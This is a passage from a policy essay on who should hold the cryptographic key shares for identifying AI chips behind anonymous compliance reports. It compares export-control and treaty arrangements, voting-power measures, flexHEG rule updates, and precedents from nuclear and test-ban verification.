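An unmasking panel could use this idea for clear cases. Each holder would keep its share in a sealed device that responds automatically when a report meets an agreed test, for example when a chip licensed for Malaysia answers a Hong Kong server too quickly to be in Malaysia. A government could still unplug its device, but it could not present that as a judgement about the evidence.

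*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how the designers dealt with suspicion of the equipment. A state might disown a signature by saying the official in charge of its key had defected. To ensure that no official ever knew the keys, the station had to generate them internally after both sides had sealed it. To look for hidden functions, one side could build several devices and let the other choose some to dismantle. Rivals could ask for both precautions at a chip factory.

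The monitoring network of the 1996 test-ban treaty also uses such methods. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures at every critical station for monitoring by many states. According to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), the network also compares each station's signals with the other stations' signals. A forged earthquake would have to match what the other stations recorded. No other instruments naturally record what a chip reports, though a second server can time the same chip.

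### What a signature can hide

A host that can read every message may still miss information hidden in the signature. Anderson describes a Carter administration proposal to move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. To prove there were no more than 100 missiles, a Soviet sensor in each silo would send Moscow a single signed bit showing whether the silo held a missile. Ten more bits hidden in the signature would have been enough to identify the silo, letting the Soviets target only the silos that held missiles.

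Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature. A rigged device can try numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encode the silo's address, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. The signature still passes every check. Anderson's remedy is to use a scheme with no random element, such as RSA.

Anonymous reports can't easily use that remedy, because the randomness in their signatures stops observers from linking two reports to the same chip. Twenty bits hidden in that randomness would be enough to identify one chip among a million, so a dishonest chipmaker could identify the sender of every report without asking any holder for a share. Some schemes would let the host's equipment re-randomise each signature before it leaves the data centre. Otherwise, the host would have to inspect the chips and their software closely enough to rule out hidden bits.

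### Approvers or votes

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, also divide keys, but to control the rules that AI chips enforce. In their design, a flexHEG processor blocks computations that break an agreed set of rules. For example, it might block training a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. The processor accepts new rules only if the right parties have signed them.

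In the basic version, those parties are a small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, and all of them must sign. Whoever assembles the device installs the approvers' public keys. Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one government or alliance to use the rules for its own ends, but it also lets the approver most tolerant of risk limit how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers worsens this problem and slows decisions.

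Requiring more signatures doesn't guarantee more scrutiny. Anderson describes how in 2007 a US Air Force plane carried six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and nobody missed them for 36 hours. Five checks should have caught the error, but crews skipped or botched all of them. People relied on each other and became careless, and five governments asked to approve an unmasking might do the same.

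The main alternative is to put rule changes to a vote. A change needs k of n votes, and some states may have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject any voting system that doesn't give them a veto. Otherwise, a majority could pass a rule that slows the type of chip one state mostly uses, or threaten to do so until that state shares its technology. Aarne and Petrie say a veto requires n−k votes, but it requires n−k+1.

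Suppose there are 100 votes and a change needs 67, so 34 can block it. If the United States and China have 30 votes each, neither has a veto, and the other 70 votes can impose a rule on either. If each has 34, both have a veto, but together they have 68 votes and can impose rules on the remaining states, whose 32 votes can't block them. Giving the remaining states a veto too, when they vote together, takes both a higher threshold and a different division of votes. If a change needs 68 votes, 33 can block it. The United States and China could then have 33 votes each and the remaining states 34, and no two of the three could pass a rule without the third.

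Aarne and Petrie reach a similar result by letting smaller states act together as one approver, which gives them a stake in the agreement. Cryptography can support this for unmasking too, for example by splitting one key share among 30 small states so that any 16 of them can use it. The states would have a joint veto, though no single state would have one. A major power might try to win over 15 of them, which would be enough to stop the others from using the share.

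Some states might accept having no veto. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government unsure whether it will lead or trail in AI might welcome a supermajority that can restrain the leader. They also describe a fallback set of rules, like a bill of rights, that would always permit small computations. A state that lost a vote could then keep its ordinary services running but could not develop frontier AI.

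### When the rules expire

A new rule achieves little if owners can keep their chips on the old one. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that each set of rules expire, perhaps after three months, so that everyone has to install the latest. A chip that has not received a new set by then locks down or falls back to a more restrictive set.

But because every approver must sign each new set, expiry lets any one of them threaten to shut the whole system down. Aarne and Petrie's solution is to let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules while negotiations continue. With three approvers, the choice of fraction has these effects:

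| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can keep the old rules running | Who can make them expire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one approver | All three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 of 3 | All three together | Any one approver |

If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Its chips could not detect that newer rules exist. Other states could have the chips report which rules they are running, but the cheating state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

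If two of the three approvers must sign, any two can refuse to extend the rules until the third meets their demands. Without an extension, all three would lose the use of their chips, so the threat is most believable if the two refusing depend less on AI or have secretly found a way around the controls. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, for instance to make a leading state share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

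### A quorum that can change

An agreement may begin with fewer members than it will eventually need. In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware should do, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) proposed that control begin with one state or a small group and widen later without requiring new chips. The chips would accept new rules from a quorum, a set number of authorised signers, and there would be "a quorum to change the quorum". An update could also permanently limit what later updates may do, so the first holders could make promises they cannot take back.

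The United States might begin as the only holder, then require signatures from Japan and the Netherlands, and eventually from China. But China would have reason to doubt that the earlier holders would ever let it in. Permanently ruling out certain uses of the power before China joined could help, but it couldn't force the others to admit China. If any three of five holders could change the list to add a member, they could also expel the other two, so changing the quorum should probably require more signatures than an ordinary decision.

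Adding parties to the group that controls unmasking is harder than adding them to the group that signs a chip's rules. Once a chip has accepted a new list of signers, it rejects rules signed only under the old list. But if the United States starts with the whole unmasking key and later divides it into shares, it can keep a copy and continue to identify chips alone. To prevent this, the enlarged group would have to generate a new key together and have the chips use it from then on. Even then, the United States could still unmask every report the chips had sent under the old key.

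### Blocked rules and blocked unmaskings

These designs govern what chips are allowed to do, while unmasking identifies the chip responsible for an action. The arithmetic of shares and vetoes applies to unmasking too, but using them there has different consequences.

| | Changing a rule | Unmasking a chip |
|---|---|---|
| If too few holders agree | The old rules continue until they expire, and then chips may lock down | The chip stays anonymous, and a violation may stay hidden |
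| If enough holders abuse their power | Chips receive a bad rule, which their owners can notice | Holders learn an identity, and the owner may never find out |
| Who gains most from blocking | A state that prefers the old rules or can escape them | The state with something to hide |
| Can holders reverse it? | Yes, with another update | No |

A state that vetoes a rule change may lose the use of its own chips when the rules expire, but it loses nothing immediately by vetoing the unmasking of chips it has smuggled. Requiring unanimity therefore protects cheaters more in unmasking decisions than in rule-making, unless the treaty penalizes a refusal to unmask.

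Expiring licences could penalise a state for blocking an unmasking. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that need a regularly renewed licence to operate, partly because a government could otherwise hide chips by claiming to have lost them. An anonymous report could double as a renewal request. If a report looked suspicious and a state blocked the unmasking, the other key-share holders could blacklist the report, as Intel's EPID scheme allowed, and the chip that sent it would fail its next renewal. Chips that never reported would also stop working.

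The investigators still would not know who had moved the chip, but the cheater would lose the use of it. However, the holders would gain a kill switch, which Chinese regulators already suspected the H20 of having. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting abuse of the switch by accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But a government could then keep licensing its own smuggled chips, and could again veto unmasking without losing anything.

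Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on checking would probably be more stable than rules built into chips, because each side can abandon restraint as soon as it catches the other cheating. That advantage depends on detecting cheating quickly, and blocking an unmasking delays detection.

### From the vendor to the verifier

A holder's share of the key protects little if someone else can rewrite the chip's firmware, its built-in software. Whoever signs firmware updates could make the chip add its serial number to every report. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the chip's vendor usually has this authority. If the parties to a treaty don't trust the vendor, they might revoke its signing key and give the authority to a verifier they choose to check compliance.

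Moving the signing authority from Nvidia to a US government verifier would not reassure China, because the signer would still be American. An unmasking scheme could instead require both countries to sign new firmware before a chip accepts it. Each could then inspect an update and refuse to sign one that leaked identities, but either could also delay an urgent security fix.

Aarne and Petrie offer an alternative for two blocs that distrust each other, and it resembles Simmons's chain. Each bloc would supply its own security processor, and everything would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. Each bloc would need to trust only its own processor, the enclosure, and the mechanism that compares the outputs. Either bloc could also stop the chips by making its own processor fail.

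Baker and colleagues also describe a design that would let a verifier see every operating licence without being able to withhold one. A few known chips belonging to the monitored state would approve the state's licences, and the verifier would watch all communication with those chips.

The same idea could give a host state reliable notice of unmaskings. The exporting government's shares would exist only inside a few sealed devices, and the host would monitor every request to them. The exporter would not need the host's permission, but it could not hide a request. As with the seismic stations, both sides would have to witness the creation of the keys, because a secret copy of the shares would let the exporter bypass the monitored devices.

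All these designs assume that a chip can protect its secrets from a government that holds the chip in its own data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of the chip's private key as the main weakness of remote location checks. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying hardware. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

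They would therefore combine features on the chip with five other largely independent sources of evidence: network monitors, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A state that blocked an unmasking might still be caught by one of these.

### Proposals for an AI agency

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to countries the agency had not found compliant, which would give states a reason to cooperate. Belfield argues that withholding chips would work because they go out of date quickly, so a country can't rely on a stockpile for long.

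Belfield thinks an agency of American allies that excludes China is more likely than one that includes it, given the antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. The proposal is therefore closer to export control by a group of allies than to a treaty between rivals. China could in principle regain access to chips by meeting the agency's standards, but it would have had little part in writing them.

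The agreement's later stages include chips that need continuing approval from "a counterparty", and large training runs that start only when "all parties" have signed. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto but doesn't say who would get one. The agency might hold a key, or the member governments might hold all the keys.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, finds hardware checks particularly attractive where rivals can't agree on an auditor they all trust. But the rivals would still have to agree on who holds the keys. The brief also mentions neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Expert estimates of how hard it would be to build hardware checks that work between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

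| Proposal | What the keys would control | Who would hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | The rules chips obey | Major states or groups of states, without naming any |
| Davidad | The rules, and who may change them | One state or a few at first, more later |
| Baker and colleagues | Chip firmware | A chosen verifier in place of the vendor |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Operating chips and starting large training runs | "A counterparty" or "all parties" |
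| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Hardware checks | Not specified |

Belfield notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Pope were among those who proposed an IAEA for AI in mid-2023. But a government might admit foreign inspectors for a week and still refuse to let a foreign body hold a permanent share of the power to identify its chips.

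## Which mixes suit export control and which suit a treaty

A list of holders shows little about how a panel will behave. In the earlier cases, the results depended on who could start a disclosure, who could stop it, who could bypass the holders, and what happened when a holder left. Someone can bypass the holders by learning an identity from another source, or by hiding a chip so well that the holders never receive a report to unmask.

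| Case | Who can start | Who can stop | Who can go around it | If a holder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's monitoring service | Nvidia | Nvidia | Owners who keep chips offline | Nobody else has its factory records |
| Chip Security Act (pending) | Commerce Department | Commerce, by waiver | Owners who keep chips offline | There is no other holder |
| American site checks in China | Commerce Department | China's Ministry of Commerce | Commerce, by blacklisting the buyer | China can stop buying, which leaves nothing new to check |
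| Bank-data agreement | US Treasury | Europol, before the transfer | Reportedly the NSA, through SWIFT's network | The Treasury still has the messages it received |
| British warrants | An agency and a minister | A judicial commissioner | An agency with its own access to the cable | The Prime Minister appoints a successor |
| Internet root key | ICANN's staff | Five of the seven officers at a site | ICANN, or a government that seizes the devices | A reserve volunteer takes over |
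| Chemical inspections | Any member state | 31 of 41 Council members | A state that clears the site before inspectors get in | The three-quarters rule still works |
| Iran nuclear deal | The IAEA | Four of eight participants, or Iran by refusing entry | Iran, by keeping the recordings | The Western states lost their majority |
| Seismic stations (design) | Nobody; the devices sign automatically | The host, by visibly cutting the cable | A builder that hides messages in signatures | The others can still rely on their own devices |

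Whether a government could bypass the holders mattered at least as much as their formal votes. Europol gained a real say only because SWIFT had moved its European messages out of American reach. Holding a cryptographic share would likewise do little to restrain a government that can find the chip in a reseller's invoices.

A state's departure from an unmasking panel is harder to manage when members hold keys than when they vote. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that although a signature proves that somebody approved an update, proving that nobody did would probably require evidence from every device containing the key. Similarly, a state that leaves the panel could not prove that it had deleted its share of the key.

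No published study appears to compare possible unmasking panels or to measure how much power each holder would have, so the scores and ratings below are inferences from the cases and arithmetic.

### How often a holder's vote decides

The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter's choice decides the outcome. On an unmasking panel, each holder's count is the number of ways the other holders could vote in which that holder's approval would turn a refusal into an unmasking. A holder's score is that count divided by the sum of all holders' counts, so the scores add up to 100%.

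Suppose a chipmaker, the exporting government, the host state, an international agency and an independent trustee each hold one share under a 3-of-5 rule. If all five decide independently, a holder's vote changes the outcome when exactly two of the other four approve, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways those four can vote. The count is the same for every holder, so each has 20% of the voting power.

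If the exporting government can compel the chipmaker, the two form a bloc that always casts two votes together. The bloc decides the outcome in 6 of 8 possibilities, whenever one or two of the other three holders approve. The host decides it in only 2 of 8, when only the bloc has approved and when the agency and the trustee have approved without the bloc. The agency and the trustee each decide it equally often. With counts of 6, 2, 2 and 2, the bloc has 50% of the voting power and the others have 16.7% each. Those three can still unmask a chip without the bloc if they all approve.

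A 4-of-5 rule gives the exporting government a veto, because the other three holders can no longer unmask anything without it. It gains this veto even though its bloc's score falls to 40% and the others' rise to 20% each, with counts of 4, 2, 2 and 2.

The trustee may also answer to the exporting government, for instance because it needs that government's certificate to operate. The bloc then has three of the five shares. Under the 3-of-5 rule it scores 100% and the host and the agency score zero, so one government controls the panel. Under the 4-of-5 rule that government would need either the host or the agency to join it.

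Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, also model a bloc as members who give their votes to one lead member. They tested three measures, including the index, against five conditions that a good measure should meet when some voters have vetoes. The index failed four, and only a measure they had devised themselves passed all five.

A simpler remedy is to measure the power to act and the power to obstruct separately, as the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1971. A holder's power to prevent is the share of successful combinations that would fail without it. Its power to initiate is the share of unsuccessful combinations that would succeed if it joined. Raising the threshold from three shares to four increases the two-share bloc's power to prevent from 75% to 100% but cuts its power to initiate from 75% to 33%. An exporter that holds this bloc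 and fears blocked unmaskings should therefore prefer the three-share threshold, even though that threshold gives it no veto.

Koki and Leonardos (2018), in *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, applied Coleman's measures to a real deadlock. In December 2014, Greece's parliament needed 180 of its 300 votes to elect a president, so 121 members could block the choice of a president without agreeing on anything else. The opposition did so, which forced early parliamentary elections.

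All these measures treat votes as independent coin tosses. *Voting in the European Union* notes that the Banzhaf index describes potential power, because in practice some coalitions are more likely than others. For example, the Commerce Department will hardly ever vote against its own request. The index is most useful for showing when one government has control despite a long list of holders. Aarne and Petrie write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but would have an incentive to make them vote together.

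### Mixes for export control

In export control, the exporting government would start nearly every unmasking. Adding other holders mainly affects how easily somebody can stop it.

A *government alone* can act fastest, and no other holder can obstruct it. This suits an exporter whose customers have nowhere else to buy, as the Gulf states' acceptance of American reporting conditions suggests. The exporter gains all the leverage that comes from knowing where chips are, and host states get only the chips in return. Buyers with an alternative may leave, and the exporter would then lose sight of their computing capacity. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that no single government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over enforcement built into chips, partly because governments tend to extend surveillance tools to new purposes. Gomes is mainly concerned with powers to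 slow or disable chips, which could do more immediate harm, but governments could also find new uses for a list of every buyer's machines.

Sole control also leaves one government with all the work. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has a single officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS carries out about 1,500 checks a year on buyers of every kind of controlled product.

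The *government plus a judge* mix requires both shares, so each holder has 50% of the power on paper. An American chip buyer would gain some protection, since the judge could ask for better evidence, as British judicial commissioners do. A foreign government would still see the two as one bloc with 100% of the power. This mix suits an exporting country that needs to satisfy its own companies and courts, but it doesn't change the balance of power between states.

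A *government plus a certified third party* is less independent than it looks. Grunewald's proposal would require importers to hire private auditors to check that nobody had diverted their chips. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise those that didn't carry them out, so an auditor would probably supply its share whenever BIS wanted a chip unmasked.

Auditors could contribute much more by inspecting sites. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. That would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme. An exporter could therefore use auditors to look for missing chips and choose someone else as the second holder.

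Avellar and Grunewald describe another check that needs no unmasking. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner who had sold the chips on could not comply. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so sending in a few more should not disrupt them much. BIS could keep making these requests while a panel was deadlocked. However, it would need a register of who owns each chip, and it would learn nothing about chips that smugglers had bought outside the register.

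A *government plus a host-side check* is the only one of these mixes that gives a foreign government a say in unmasking. An agency in the host country would hold a required share and check each request against agreed grounds. Europol takes two days on average to approve American requests for bank data, and a similar pace might be just fast enough to catch smuggled servers before they move. Europol approved all 33 requests it received in three years, which suggests that an exporter might expect similar approval rates from a host that benefits from cooperating.

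The host might stall instead of refusing. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless enough governments object in time, but a chip can't be unmasked without the host's cryptographic share. The host would therefore have to keep its share in a sealed device that responds automatically when the time runs out.

The exporter would lose secrecy and some speed but would still control the next shipment, so the mix suits hosts that want more chips, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. It would not suit China, which could use the veto to protect a military buyer.

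Small host countries could share a verification agency. Gomes proposes regional attestation authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) or Mercosur in South America, so that richer countries don't do all the verifying. A regional agency would be less likely than a national one to protect a local reseller. But Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places with a high risk of diversion. All three belong to ASEAN, so its members might share an interest in ignoring diversion.

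The United States could combine two of these mixes by requiring shares from the Commerce Department, an American judge and the host. Two of the three shares would be American, but the two governments would have equal power because all three shares would be required. The judge would protect companies from their own government without reducing the host's power. This is probably the best arrangement for a host that depends on American supply, provided that Congress also limits Commerce's power to collect the same information from resellers and data centres.

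### Two rivals and an agency

Suppose the United States and its allies hold one share, China and its partners hold another, and an international agency holds the third. The Banzhaf index gives each holder a third of the voting power under both a 2-of-3 and a 3-of-3 rule. By Coleman's measures, however, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 raises each holder's power to prevent an unmasking from 50% to 100% and lowers its power to initiate one from 50% to 14%.

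Real votes would differ even more than that. If one rival accuses the other and both know whose chip is at stake, the accuser will vote yes and the suspect will probably vote no. The agency's vote then decides every dispute under 2-of-3 but none under 3-of-3, where the suspect's vote is enough to block the unmasking.

The 2-of-3 rule is therefore much better at catching cheaters, but it gives most of the leverage to the agency, and so to anyone who can influence it. A rival that controlled the agency's director, or stole its share, could unmask every chip by itself. The removal of the OPCW's director-general in 2002 gives China some reason to worry. The two rivals could also unmask any other country's chip without asking the agency, so smaller states would have no protection when Washington and Beijing agreed.

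The *3-of-3 rule* gives the suspect a veto, which major states would probably insist on. The agency's share would then mainly protect third countries, since the two rivals could not unmask those countries' chips without the agency.

Whether the rivals can live with vetoes depends on how much a cheater gains from delay. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model in which two states race to build advanced AI. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If *W* is the value of winning, *c* the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the first cheater's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, cheating does not pay as long as

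*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1.

With a *W* of 1.5 and a *c* of 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *p* stays below about 74%. If prompt unmasking held *p* at 60%, cheating would be worth 0.81, less than keeping the agreement. If a veto delayed unmasking long enough for the cheater to raise *p* to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would no longer be stable. The 60% and 80% are invented, and nobody knows the real values, but the example shows how a delay could matter more than the vote.

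A 3-of-3 panel can unmask a rival's chip only if that rival agrees, so the rule needs a quick and serious consequence for refusing, such as an inspection that begins unless a large majority objects. Two rivals are more likely to sign a treaty with those terms than to trust an agency with the deciding share.

Greece's constitution is a model for a possible compromise. If the 180-vote rule led to deadlock and new elections, the next parliament could elect a president with 151 votes. A treaty might likewise require all three shares at first and accept two after 48 hours. But any two shares that are mathematically enough after 48 hours are also enough before then, so sealed devices would have to enforce the wait.

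### When nobody knows whose chip it is

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties can stop a state from voting on an inspection of its own territory because the request names the place. A request to unmask an anonymous report can't name the suspect state, because the vote is about whether to identify that state. The guilty state may therefore be one of the voters, perhaps with a veto.

A veto holder will find it harder to shield its own chips if it doesn't know whose chip it would unmask. Suppose that the United States and China both have vetoes, and that 100 reports look suspicious in one year, 60 from American chips and 40 from Chinese ones. If Washington could tell them apart, it could refuse the 60 and approve the 40. Otherwise, its only sure way to protect its own chips is to refuse all 100. That would also protect any Chinese violations, and Washington would struggle to explain so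 many refusals.

The choice is easier for a government that knows it is cheating and believes its rival is not, because it can assume that every suspicious report comes from its own chips.

States might also accept the voting rules more easily if they don't know whom future votes will hurt, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for votes on chip rules. When a chip rule is put to a vote, each state can usually see whom it would hurt, but an anonymous unmasking request could keep that hidden until after the vote.

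Often, though, the context will give the answer away:

- A signature shows which group a chip belongs to. If chips licensed for Malaysia form one group, Malaysia knows that a report from that group concerns its own buyers.
- A location precise enough to identify a country usually identifies the suspect in a treaty dispute, because a state that cheats will probably do so on its own territory.
- If each manufacturer's chips sign as a separate group, a report from a Huawei chip points to China, since Huawei sells few AI chips abroad.
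- A report of a very large training run points to the few states with enough chips to do it.
- A host that inspects its chips' reports before they leave the country, as the Soviet Union would have done with seismic readings, can keep copies. It will recognise a report when the panel asks to unmask it.

In export control, at least one of these clues will nearly always be present. The host-side agency will know that the request concerns a chip licensed for its country, though it may not know which buyer is involved. The exporter should therefore plan for a holder that knows its own side is under suspicion.

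A treaty could hide more by having all countries' chips sign as one group and report only that they had broken a rule, without saying where. If a host might keep copies, a server could re-encrypt the hidden identity before sending it to the holders, so that it no longer matched the copies but still identified the same chip. The server would have to prove that it had not substituted another chip. The holders would also see less of the evidence, so it would be harder for them to judge whether the grounds for unmasking a chip were good.

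Rivals could instead reveal which state is responsible for a chip, then exclude that state from unmasking it. Each report could have two layers of encryption. Opening the outer layer would show only the responsible state. The inner layer would hold the chip's identity, and the responsible state would have no share of its key. China and the agency would hold the inner shares for an American chip, and the United States and the agency would hold them for a Chinese one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes different approval thresholds for different kinds of update, but no published scheme for AI chips appears to use layers like these.

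This would build the inspection treaties' voting rule into the cryptography, but it would also take away each major power's veto over its own chips. In exchange, either power might demand a veto over opening the outer layer, and then the unknown suspect could block the vote again.

### From export control to a treaty

A treaty would have to cover chips that export control does not. The Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States, which has roughly three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites. China has about 15%. Beijing would gain little from a treaty that checked only exported chips, so American data centres would have to accept the same reports and risk of unmasking. Chinese manufacturers would have to build compatible features into their own chips.

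Control of the measuring equipment would have to change too. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to set up the servers that time chips' replies, at a cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that anyone who controls a server can falsify its measurements, so rivals would need servers from both sides near each important site, or servers that both sides had inspected.

Hardware built for export control might be reusable under a treaty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that the power to set a chip's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The new holders of the unmasking power would still need a new key, since the United States might keep a copy of the old one.

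China would also have to trust chips that an American company designed, and Baker and colleagues say that insecure ones may need replacing. Scher and Thiergart say it would be faster to put a mutually trusted flexHEG processor beside the AI chip. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce the devices and retrofit existing chips. Ansari expects the more demanding treaty tools, such as meters that count a chip's calculations, to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Export checks could start in about a year, so an export scheme would probably operate for years before a treaty panel could replace it.

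The United States would give up the most in a move from export control to a treaty. It would lose its sole control over identification and expose its own data centres to scrutiny, but would gain information about Chinese-made chips that export control can't provide. China would gain a veto or an equal vote, but would have to open up an industry it has built partly to escape American monitoring. Smaller host states could lose bargaining power. Malaysia, for example, holds a required share under a host-side check, but would hold none under a panel of the two rivals and an agency unless the treaty created a joint share for smaller states.

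The American position will probably weaken over time. Ansari estimates that the concentration of advanced chipmaking, which lets a few governments demand new features, could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. Before then, Washington would have more to offer China but less need to offer it. Gomes suggests that rules enforced through hardware should expire unless governments renew them. Congress could apply that to an export scheme by setting a date after which chips stop encrypting their identities to a key under American control. Washington would then have to decide openly whether to extend its control, though the deadline would not make the two governments agree on new holders of the key.
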